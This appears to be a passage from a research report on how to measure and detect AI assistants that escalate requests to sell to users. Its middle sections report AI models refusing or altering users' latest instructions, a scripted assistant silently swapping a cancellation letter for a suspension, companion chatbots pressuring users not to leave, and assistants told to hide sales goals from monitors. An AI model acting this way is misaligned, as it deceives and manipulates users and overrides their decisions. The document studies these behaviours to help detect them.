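The sleep company in the opening example, whose assistant spent ten days working up to a $240 annual programme, could measure the effect by randomly assigning customers to the sequence or to the price page. Any initial differences between the two groups would then be due to chance. Comparing the sales records of customers who went through the sequence with those of customers who bought from the price page would be less reliable, because people who go straight to a price page are probably keener to buy.

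The company would assign each new user who asks about sleep to one of three groups. In the staged group, the assistant offers the free plan, asks its questions, suggests the tracker and makes the $240 offer on day 10. In the upfront group, it makes that offer in its first reply, with all the terms. In the announced group, it follows the staged sequence but tells users on day 1 what it will offer on day 10 and at what price.

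In the first two groups, the sequence effect is the staged rate minus the announced rate. It measures how much the company gained by holding back the offer.

The company should assign people to groups, rather than conversations, because an assistant with a memory carries information from one conversation into the next. It should assign them before the opening request and count everyone it assigned, including those who left on day 2. The price, the refund terms and the assistant's manner should be the same in every group. The last day a purchase counts should also be the same, because someone who declines on day 1 may come back and buy on day 12.

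This experiment exposes paying customers to a tactic that may harm them, so the company should exclude children, offer refunds and explain the sequence afterwards. An outside researcher can avoid charging anyone by giving volunteers money that they can spend on the product or keep. People may spend this money more freely than their own, so the acceptance rates would be a poor forecast of sales, but the difference between groups would still help measure the tactic's effect.

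### How many people it takes

Suppose the company expects 9% of the upfront group and 18% of the staged group to buy. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, which they call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 18% and 9%, this gives 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.0819) ÷ 0.0081, or 222. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 225.

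Smaller effects need far more people, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting the meal-plan difference used earlier, 14% against 9%, would take about 640 people per group. Estimating the size of an effect precisely also takes more people than detecting it. If two groups of 225 people had rates of exactly 18% and 9%, the 95% confidence interval for the sequence effect would run from about 3 to 15 percentage points. The company would know that the sequence sold more programmes, but not whether it added a third to sales or more than doubled them.

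### Counting the purchases people regret

Acceptance, reversal and endorsement are all worth recording. A reversal is when a buyer cancels or claims a refund without prompting, say within 30 days. The company measures endorsement after explaining the whole path to the buyer, as in the test described earlier. A low number of reversals is only weak evidence that buyers are content, since people forget to cancel. The company should ask about endorsement only after the 30 days are over, because the explanation will prompt some people to cancel.

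Comparing staged buyers with upfront buyers, as the endorsement test does, has a weakness. Random assignment makes the groups alike, but it doesn't make the buyers alike. A sequence that doubles sales must bring in people who would have refused the upfront offer, and they may be less enthusiastic customers however the company treats them. The solution is to report each outcome as a share of everyone assigned. If 80% of upfront buyers and 50% of staged buyers keep the programme after the explanation, the results look like this:

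| Outcome per 100 people assigned | Staged | Upfront | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought and kept the programme | 9.0 | 7.2 | +1.8 |
| Bought and took the refund | 9.0 | 1.8 | +7.2 |
| Did not buy | 82.0 | 91.0 | −9.0 |

In this invented case, buyers give up four-fifths of the extra purchases once they understand how the company got them to buy. An experiment with 225 people per group could detect the rise in refunds, which takes only about 150 per group. It could not show whether the sequence also led to more purchases that people were happy with, because distinguishing 9.0% from 7.2% takes about 3,600 per group. A company claiming that customers are glad of the sequence would therefore need a much larger experiment than a critic pointing to refunds.

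### A chatbot that asks for a star rating first

The most direct test of a chatbot using the foot-in-the-door technique comes from Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021). They asked German volunteers recruited through Facebook groups to find out from a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked half of the participants to rate it with one to five stars, then asked whether they would fill in a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes. It asked the other half only about the questionnaire.

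The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. One version called itself Alex, made small talk and responded to the user's mood, while the other did none of this.

| Chatbot | Agreed without the star rating | Agreed after the star rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

Among the 153 people analyzed, the star rating multiplied the odds of agreeing by 2.5. The study used a true incremental-commitment sequence, with an opening request, a larger request the chatbot had not mentioned, and an upfront comparison. The effect is close to the one Ferguson and colleagues found for charitable requests between people.

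However, the estimate is imprecise: its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 6.2, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. Reliably detecting a difference of this size, roughly 74% against 86%, would take about 170 people per group, which is more than the whole experiment had. Small studies that reach statistical significance also tend to overestimate the effect.

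A more serious problem is that the researchers removed 22 people who declined to give a star rating. They followed earlier foot-in-the-door studies, reasoning that the technique applies only to people who have granted the small request. But nobody in the comparison group had the chance to decline a star rating, so people who dislike giving feedback were removed only from the other group. Its remaining participants would have been more willing than the comparison group to fill in a questionnaire even if the star rating had no effect.

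The paper doesn't give the size of each group, but an even split allows a rough calculation. Adding the 22 people back to the 153 gives 175, or about 88 without the star rating and 87 with it. About 65 of the 88 agreed to the questionnaire (74%). Of the 87, 65 gave a rating and about 56 of these agreed. The result for the full group then depends on what the missing 22 would have said:

- If all 22 had refused the questionnaire, 56 of 87 would have agreed (64%), and the star rating would have lowered agreement by about 9 points.
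- If they had agreed as often as the comparison group did, the total would be about 72 of 87 (83%), an increase of 9 points.
- If all 22 had agreed, the total would be 78 of 87 (90%), an increase of 16 points.

People who won't tap a star are unlikely to volunteer for a seven-minute questionnaire, so the true figure is probably in the lower part of this range and could be zero. The researchers also excluded 97 people who failed checks at the end, including a question about whether the chatbot had requested feedback twice. These exclusions could have biased the comparison in either direction, and there were too many of them to put useful bounds on the bias.

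The stakes were also low. The questionnaire required only a few minutes and no money, and the conversation ended whatever people chose, so the experiment measured whether they agreed to the questionnaire rather than whether they completed it. The second request also came immediately after the first. When a person makes both requests with no delay, the tactic has backfired, as described earlier. It apparently did not here, perhaps because a rating and a questionnaire feel like parts of one task.

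The chatbot's human-like manner had the larger effect, multiplying the odds of agreement by about 4. A tester who gave the staged group a warm assistant and the upfront group a plain one would therefore mostly measure the effect of warmth. The researchers found no sign that the star rating worked better when the chatbot felt more like a person, but with 153 participants, the experiment had little power to detect such an interaction. They concluded that the rating worked through people's wish to be consistent with themselves.

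The nearest evidence on personal disclosures comes from a questionnaire. Themistocleous found in *Disclosure decisions* that people revealed most when the invasive questions came late, after easy ones. Explaining why the researcher wanted the information also increased disclosure. The effect of question order suggests that an assistant could get users to disclose more by starting with harmless questions. But the order may simply have put people at ease. Respondents also expect more questions once they open a questionnaire, whereas a user who asks about a weekend away does not expect a request for two years of bank transactions.

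### When a committed user changes course

Agreeing to an earlier request could also affect users who later want to withdraw. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant treats what it has learned about a user as a reason to resist the user's latest instruction. This differs from the incremental-commitment tactic because the assistant isn't working towards a larger request, but it shows what can happen when an assistant uses a person's earlier statements against her present decision.

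Yang began with 118 public reports from users. In one, a person asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told the assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The cases differ because the programmer had given permission in advance, as had the woman who asked her assistant to hold her to three runs a week.

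To see how common the behaviour was across models, Yang wrote a scenario about an executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. Each of six models had 45 conversations about the decision with a simulated executive, each lasting ten rounds. The executive defended the removal in some conversations, wavered in some, and came to regret it in others. The executive then asked for a letter that contradicted the conversation, either offering Alex the job back or announcing an outside search.

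Yang also ran 15 conversations per model on a scenario in which a founder spends ten rounds planning to take a company public, then decides to keep it private and asks for an email telling the board.

| Model | Alex: letters delivered, of 45 | Of those, letters with unrequested changes | Board email: faithful | Board email: different decision | Board email: withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
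| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the email) | 45 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

The conversation history caused the resistance. When five of the models received the same requests about Alex without the history, they wrote all 130 letters. With the history, the models withheld 73 of 270. In 49 of those 73 cases, they asked the executive to explain or reconsider instead of refusing outright. Two model judges agreed that 44 of these 49 replies cited the executive's own earlier statements or commitments. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. A model can therefore develop a habit of quoting people's commitments back to them without having a sales goal, and a company that adds a sales goal could benefit from that habit.

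GPT-5.5 delivered most reliably, writing every letter. When the executive invited comments afterwards, it gave an opinion on the decision, based on the conversation, all 45 times. In the board-email scenario, however, GPT-5.4 never carried out the founder's decision to drop the company's plans to go public. In 13 of 15 cases, it wrote that the company was pausing or delaying them.

Some of this resistance is good advice. A human adviser who had heard ten rounds of reasons for removing Alex would probably ask what had changed before drafting a job offer, especially since Yang's simulated executive gave no reason for the reversal. The adviser could also write the letter and add her doubts below it. Yang counted a letter with doubts attached as delivered, so the 73 refusals are cases in which the model withheld the letter. Changing the founder's decision in the email is much harder to defend.

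### What 360 people did when the assistant resisted

Yang then tested the effect of these behaviours on people. In July 2026, 360 American adults took part in a role-play in which they had invested $10,000 in a start-up. Each chose and ranked reasons for supporting the start-up, then wrote a letter with an AI assistant urging six other investors to join. Sending the letter committed the participants in front of others. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor pulled out $6,000. All 360 chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement saying why, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

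Yang scripted six replies for the assistant and randomly assigned each participant to one. The assistant either wrote the requested cancellation letter, questioned the decision while quoting the participant's top reason for investing, questioned it without quoting anything, asked permission to give its view, openly resisted, or wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without indicating the change.

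| Assistant's response | People | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | Finally preferred to suspend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the letter | 60 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Questioned, quoting their reason | 62 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned, quoting nothing | 60 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked permission to advise | 61 | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted | 57 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
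| Substituted a suspension letter | 60 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

The substituted letter had the most striking effect. Of the 60 people who received it, 45 (75%) sent it, even though they had asked to cancel minutes earlier. Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, these participants rated the assistant as no more inclined to question them or change their minds than did people whose assistant had obeyed. The result concerns deception and inattention more than commitment, because an assistant that silently altered the letter might well have succeeded with people who had never written to other investors.

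Reopening the decision reduced the share of people who sent anything from 88% to between 47% and 61%, but every letter they did send was a cancellation. Part of the drop may come from the extra work for participants, since the obedient assistant supplied a draft immediately, while the others supplied one only after the participant repeated the request or chose to proceed. Even asking permission to comment reduced sending about as much as open resistance did.

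The comparison most relevant to incremental commitment is between the two assistants that questioned the decision. Quoting the participant's own reason lowered the rate of sending by 8.2 percentage points more than questioning without quoting it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 25-point reduction to a 9-point increase. The experiment therefore detected no effect of quoting, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one. Detecting a true difference of 8 points would take about 580 people per group.

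The last column shows why a comparison group matters. Among people whose assistant wrote the letter without objecting, 43.3% preferred to suspend the investment. The figure in the substitution group was 70%, so the difference to attribute to the assistant is 27 points, not the full 70%. The high baseline may mean that the public commitment was pulling people back, or that they didn't feel strongly about an imaginary investment. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every participant had sent the first letter. Adding a group that had never urged anyone to invest would show how much the commitment contributed.

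It is also unclear whether the assistant harmed the people who hesitated. If nearly half would have changed their minds anyway, a pause before an irreversible letter may have helped some of them. People who asked to hear the assistant's view reverted more often than those who declined it (67.6% against 41.7%), but those who asked may have been less certain from the start.

Yang excluded another 125 participants because an incident on the recruitment platform had produced suspiciously fast responses. Including them barely changes the rates of sending. The study's main limits are that it used one fictional investment, a scripted assistant, and a history that lasted minutes rather than months.

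### Pressure that needs no earlier agreement

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have an obvious reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to six such apps. On average, five of the apps replied with emotional pressure in 37.4% of cases. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

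The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. The most effective, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 messages. People stayed for 63 seconds when the chatbot pretended to grab their arm, and for 42 seconds when it pleaded that it existed only for them.

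People stayed mainly out of curiosity, and wrote back partly out of anger. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In a sample of conversations that continued after participants said goodbye, about three-quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. The pressure worked without any earlier agreement, so it is a related tactic that a rule against incremental commitment would not cover.

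One of the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues does bear on commitment. It tested the hook on 1,160 people who had talked for either 5 or 15 minutes. If investing time in a conversation made people more reluctant to leave, the hook should have worked better after the longer chat, but the length made no detectable difference. That counts against a simple sunk-cost explanation of why people stay. It is weak evidence about ten days of small agreements, since nobody in either group had agreed to anything beyond taking part.

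In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the arm-grabbing reply scored 74 and the pleading reply 70, against 46 for a neutral one. The curiosity hook, which held people longest, scored 43, so it made them no more inclined to leave than the neutral reply did. A company that adjusted its assistant until complaints stopped could therefore end up using the most effective form of pressure.

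### A sponsored book and a second choice

Sales assistants can also steer people within a single conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited readers no better than the rest.

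When an ordinary search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than chance. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. The neutral chatbot's results show that the instruction to persuade, rather than the conversational format, caused nearly all of the increase. The results did not differ reliably among the five models.

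The chatbots didn't build on earlier agreements. Success was most closely associated with adding warnings about the other books and describing those books briefly and flatly. Because the models chose their own techniques, the researchers caution that these associations may not be causal.

Salvi and colleagues also provide the best existing model for measuring endorsement. After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. Between 30% and 39% of people kept their book the first time, with no reliable difference between groups. After the explanation, the share fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points with the search engine, which could be chance.

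Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced choices people largely stood by. The totals support this, but 5 points out of roughly 35 means about one in seven of the people keeping their book gave it up. Most participants had preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so few can have been strongly attached to their choice. A test with a $240 programme might produce either more regret, because more money is at stake, or more effort to justify the purchase.

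The explanation may also change people's answers. In one group, the chatbot's sponsored books were clearly labeled, and the researchers had warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products. The share of this group who kept the book still fell by 5 points after the debriefing, as much as in the groups that had received no warning. They may have ignored the labels, or they may have reacted to hearing researchers describe the experiment as a study of manipulation. An investigator can check by giving half of the buyers a plain list of the requests they received, in order, and the other half an account that also names the tactic. If only the second account produces refunds, naming the tactic causes much of the regret.

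Warnings and labels had little effect on the original choice either. With both, 55.5% of people picked a sponsored book, which was not reliably different from 61.2%. This is a reason to test disclosure instead of assuming that it works, but it does not show that announcing a target request would fail. People who see a "sponsored" label learn that the seller has an interest, whereas the announced group in the sleep experiment would learn what decision was coming and what it would cost.

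Studies of steering need a comparison group, because people who are asked whether an assistant steered them often haven't noticed. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed bias and 40.7% chose a sponsored book.

### Connecting behaviour with effect

How often a model uses a tactic doesn't determine how strongly the tactic affects people. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* therefore measures "propensity" (how a model behaves) separately from "efficacy" (how it affects the people who talk to it). Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some decisions carry real stakes, so the researchers can record what people do as well as what they believe. The researchers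 also examine whether particular manipulative cues in a conversation correlate with changes in the participant.

This work concerns manipulation in general, but its separation of propensity from efficacy also suits incremental commitment. The simulated tests described earlier estimate propensity, and the randomised experiment estimates efficacy. Inferring efficacy from the conversations alone is risky, because an assistant may use the tactic mostly on people who are already hesitating, and it would then appear alongside many refusals even if it worked. Randomly assigning people to the sequence of requests avoids this bias.

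A company can use both numbers to estimate the scale of the problem. In the earlier worked example, the tactic's corrected rate under the sales goal was 27.5%. If the tactic raised acceptance by 9 points wherever it appeared, it would add about 25,000 acceptances per million conversations. This estimate depends on the 27.5%, which comes from simulated users, so the company also needs to measure how often the tactic occurs with its customers.

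## Detecting the tactic in live conversations

Finding out how often an assistant uses the tactic on its customers requires looking at real conversations. Four kinds of observer could do this, and each sees a different part of the evidence.

| Who looks | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's developer | Conversations in its own app, and what training rewarded | A deployer's sales, refunds and notifications |
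| The deployer | Its instructions, the assistant's memory, every session, payments and cancellations | How the developer trained the model |
| An outside auditor | Transcripts that users or companies hand over, and conversations the auditor starts | The instructions, and most other users' conversations |
| The user's own software, such as a browser extension | Each message on that device as it arrives | The instructions, other users, and sessions on other devices |

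The deployer is best placed to detect the tactic but has little reason to look for it if the tactic increases sales. Outsiders usually don't have access to the assistant's instructions, which are often the best evidence that it was pursuing an undisclosed target.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can work out from the conversation alone. They gave assistants hidden sales goals, such as steering an airline customer towards a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. They then trained classifiers to detect when a sales push exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as money worries. On test sets in which half of the pushes were exploitative, the best classifier was right 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the assistant's reply. Language models without special training were right at most 62% of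 the time.

It was much harder to tell whether a push came from the company's goal or the model's own preference. The researchers measured how often a classifier ranked a push with a company goal behind it above one without, where 50% is chance. The score was about 95% when the instructions stated the goal openly. When the instructions also told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the score fell to 61%, and to 53% for commercial models that the classifiers had not seen in training. Two people who labelled 50 of these disguised replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the classifiers on several styles of instruction raised the 53% to 84%, but most of the gain depended on having training examples of hidden goals.

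An auditor who sees only a single exchange can often identify an objectionable message but not who is responsible for it. A longer history gives the auditor more evidence.

### Signals that need the whole history

Five signals appear only when someone reads a user's sessions together:

- The requests become more costly in money, time or personal information.
- The assistant mentions earlier agreements or progress when it asks for something new.
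- Important terms, such as the price, first appear after the user has agreed to several steps.
- The assistant answers a refusal with a smaller request, and later returns to the one the user refused.
- The conversation moves away from what the user first wanted, and the assistant makes most of the turns.

Even a short piece of context can change how a reply should be labeled. Jiang and colleagues took replies that pushed a sale and reversed what the customer had disclosed, so that "money is extremely tight" became "money is not an issue". This changed the correct label for 4,226 replies whose wording stayed the same. A classifier given only those replies did no better than chance, while one also given the customer's message was right 96% of the time.

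To record the signals, a reviewer or a language model can write one row for each request. The meal-plan case from earlier, in which a man asked a recipe app for a week of cheap dinners, would look like this:

| Day | Request | Cost to him | Earlier agreement mentioned | What he knows about the yearly plan | Link to cheap dinners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Accept a free seven-day plan | A few minutes | None | Nothing | Direct |
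| 2 | Describe his weight, blood pressure and family illnesses | Health information | The free plan | Nothing | Partial |
| 5 | Start a free trial of a tailored plan | Card number | None | Nothing | Weak |
| 18 | Pay for a year | $119 | Eleven dinners cooked, and his wish to avoid a stroke like his father's | Price and terms, for the first time | Weak |

The costs rise over the four requests, the plan appears only in the last one, and that same message reminds him of what he has done and said. The signal about refusals is absent because he refused nothing. A monitor that read only the day-18 session would see a clear price and an easy way to decline.

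A timeline for a good maths tutor would also show harder requests and reminders of progress, but the target, quadratic equations, would appear in the first row. The late appearance of the target is therefore the most useful of the five signals for avoiding false alarms about ordinary help. It doesn't prove that the assistant was pursuing the yearly plan on day 1, which an investigator can only show with the company's instructions or timelines from customers who wanted different things.

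Researchers have yet to test a detector on histories like this one. The detectors described here read one exchange or, at most, one transcript.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 conversation in 200 contains the tactic, counting all of a user's sessions with an assistant as one conversation. A classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the conversations with the tactic, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of those without it. These are optimistic figures for such a subtle pattern. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

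| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the tactic | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Does not contain it | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,425 | 94,575 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 alarms are correct, or about 8%. The classifier wrongly flags a small share of the conversations that don't contain the tactic, but those outnumber the conversations that do by 199 to 1. Its specificity would have to be about 99.5% for half of the alarms to be correct.

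Published accuracy figures can overstate how many of a detector's alarms would be correct in real use, because test sets contain a far higher share of bad conversations. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) tested SHIELD, a language model instructed to supervise companion chatbots, on 498 replies to artificial prompts about matters such as over-attachment, guilt-tripping and isolation from friends. SHIELD caught 59.4% of the inappropriate replies and passed 94.9% of the appropriate ones, and 63.3% of its alarms were correct. But 12.9% of the replies in the test were inappropriate. If only 1 in 200 had been, about 5.5% of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates.

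SHIELD's test also used single exchanges and one human annotator, so the error rates are uncertain. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety filter tested as the supervisor, caught none of the inappropriate replies. A company should not assume that its existing filter for dangerous content will detect emotional pressure, let alone a slow sales sequence.

With these numbers, an alarm can justify a closer look but not an accusation or an automatic penalty. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each history, the 5,425 alarms would take about 900 hours. Checking them with a second, equally accurate classifier could leave about 650 alarms, of which 62% would be correct, if the two classifiers made unrelated mistakes. Together they would then miss 95 of the 500 real cases instead of 50. But their mistakes would probably be related, because both could easily flag a fitness coach who celebrates a client's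 progress.

Reviewers can sample the passed conversations for missed cases, as in the simulated tests, but this is slow for live ones. With 50 missed cases among 94,575 passed conversations, they would have to read about 1,900 to expect to find one.

Comparing products is a better use of an imperfect classifier than judging single conversations. If one assistant uses the tactic in 0.5% of conversations and another in 5%, the classifier will flag about 5.4% of the first assistant's conversations and 9.3% of the second's. With 10,000 conversations from each, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, even though nobody can say which of the flagged conversations are guilty. An investigator can also estimate the true rate:

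true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the second assistant, the formula gives (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. The estimate is fragile when the tactic is rare. If the first assistant's false-alarm rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the formula would give a true rate of 1.1%, more than twice the correct figure. So the investigator has to measure the classifier's errors separately for each product, especially when comparing a fitness coach, which has good reasons to mention past effort, with a shop. Comparing one assistant before and after a change to its instructions avoids much of this problem.

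### What large studies of real conversations can measure

Developers can already study conversations in bulk. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that uses language models to find patterns across millions of conversations, so that human researchers see summaries of groups of conversations instead of the raw text.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this approach on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. This differs from incremental commitment, but the study shows how to search real conversations for something rare and subtle.

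A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what happened in them, and the system then grouped similar descriptions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000.

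The base-rate problem applies here because a false-alarm rate of 0.076% could produce that result even if there were no real cases. Sharma and colleagues checked the larger model against human labels, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of the human grade on a four-level scale. This suggests that gross errors are rare, but it is weak evidence about a rate this small, and they warn against treating their figures as precise. Their comparisons are more informative. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, against less than 1% of those about software development.

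Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts. If the man with the meal plan opened a new chat each time, the same method would treat his case as four unrelated conversations and miss the sequence. The method can still detect escalation within one conversation, which it found in most groups of conversations involving distorted beliefs. To search for incremental commitment, a developer would have to link each user's sessions, produce a timeline of requests, and count timelines instead of chats.

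### Why complaints are a weak detector

Waiting for complaints takes much less work than searching logs, but it relies on users to notice the tactic and report it. In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether users notice and resist dark patterns, using AI Watchdog, a prototype monitor that appears beside a chat as a cartoon dog and barks when it detects one. The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were scripted to contain a dark pattern, such as flattery or a biased description of a hotel, and each of these led to a decision. Participants could flag any suspicious message by clicking an icon.

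| Group (30 people each) | Followed the steered suggestions | Flagged the scripted messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reliably reduced compliance compared with no help. For example, 50% of people without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower-rated, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. But 80% of all participants flagged nothing, and the warnings did not make people report more manipulation afterwards, so people can evidently resist a suggestion without identifying it as manipulative.

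The groups were too small to rank the four kinds of help, and participants faced no consequences for following a bad suggestion. The study also measured compliance only when the chatbot was steering people, so it is unclear whether the warnings made them warier of good suggestions too. People who got the dismissable warning saw nearly 13 alerts on average, and about a third of these came after replies with no scripted dark pattern. Dark patterns would probably be rarer in real use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of alerts, and people might learn to ignore them all.

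Software that detects incremental commitment could avoid some of this by stating a fact instead of making an accusation. On day 18, it might tell the man that the yearly plan and its price had just appeared for the first time. That would be true whether or not the company had done anything wrong. The notice would need its own test, since none of the five patterns in AI Watchdog was a sequence of growing requests.

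The flagging results help explain why few customers would complain. Participants had a flagging icon in front of them, and some had just read descriptions of the patterns, but a customer who has bought a meal plan would have to work out the sequence without help, remember how it began, and find somewhere to report it. Participants who trusted AI more also followed more of the steered suggestions and reported less manipulation. These correlations were modest, but they suggest that complaints may come disproportionately from the people the tactic affects least.

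A chat can also make a series of intrusive questions harder to notice. In *GUI vs CUI*, a thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, Balliu (2026) showed 22 people mock-ups of the same dark patterns on web pages and in chatbots. When a shop demanded unnecessary personal data, 74% of those who described the web page mentioned it, compared with 25% for the chatbot. Participants found the chatbot version more comfortable, and several praised it as helpful. Shi and colleagues' participants similarly saw some dark patterns as normal politeness.

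When a chatbot obstructed a request or added something without telling them, Balliu's participants trusted it less than the equivalent web page. Complaints may therefore reveal a chatbot that refuses to cancel a subscription sooner than one that asks for a little more each day. The percentages are rough because the study had only 22 participants and used static mock-ups. Balliu also found that explaining a pattern before asking people whether they had noticed it inflated the apparent detection rate by about 27 percentage points. An investigator should therefore ask customers for their own account before describing the tactic.

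Satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were much lower where users had already acted against their values, often because they said they regretted it. A deployer that relied on ratings would hear from users who had recognised a mistake and come back to say so, but might count the others as satisfied.

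Complaints are still valuable when they arrive, because they often come with a transcript and can show an investigator which product to examine.

### Privacy and auditors' access

Searching for incremental commitment is more intrusive than searching for a single forbidden sentence, because the monitor has to keep a person's history and link it across sessions. In the meal-plan case, that history includes the man's blood pressure, his card details and his father's stroke. In the base-rate example, reviewers who opened every flagged history would read the private conversations of 4,975 wrongly flagged people per 100,000.

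Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that a monitor like theirs should run on the user's own device. They cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and warn that a company reading every turn could learn which users are easiest to steer. Their own prototype sent the text to a large model on the researchers' server, but they chose a model with freely available weights so that others could eventually run something similar locally.

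A timeline can reduce the exposure because it does not need to contain the conversation. An entry such as "Day 2: health question, answered" is enough to count rising requests across thousands of users, but a reviewer will sometimes need the text to judge whether the question was relevant to the man's dinners. A reasonable arrangement would store only the short timelines centrally, leave the full history with the user or deployer, and require the user's permission before a reviewer opens it.

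Outside auditors, by contrast, struggle to get any conversations at all. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that anyone can study public posts on social media, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Auditors may therefore have to ask users to donate their histories. Donors are unlikely to be typical users, and finding a rare pattern requires many of them. If 1 history in 200 contained the tactic, a random sample of 85 (the number of complete ChatGPT histories in Hiniker and colleagues' study) would contain no cases about 65% of the time. An auditor would need about 600 histories for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

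Companies can also open their records voluntarily, but Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, notes that they can later withdraw access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, and in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from the largest platforms and search engines.

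That route now applies to at least part of ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that it had until the end of November to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function is now subject to requirements for risk assessments, independent audits and data access. It is unsettled how far the supervision will extend beyond search, and the designation does not cover a recipe company's own assistant.

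For smaller products, an auditor can open test accounts, ask for different things and compare the timelines. This exposes no real customer's data, but the auditor would still have to infer the company's aim from the assistant's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting many companies' assistants could require each company to register its commercial goals. The auditor could then compare the date the recipe company registered its $119 plan as a goal with the row of the timeline where the customer first heard of the plan. A register would miss goals that nobody wrote down, so auditors would still need to compare conversations.

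## Rules and training that developers can adopt

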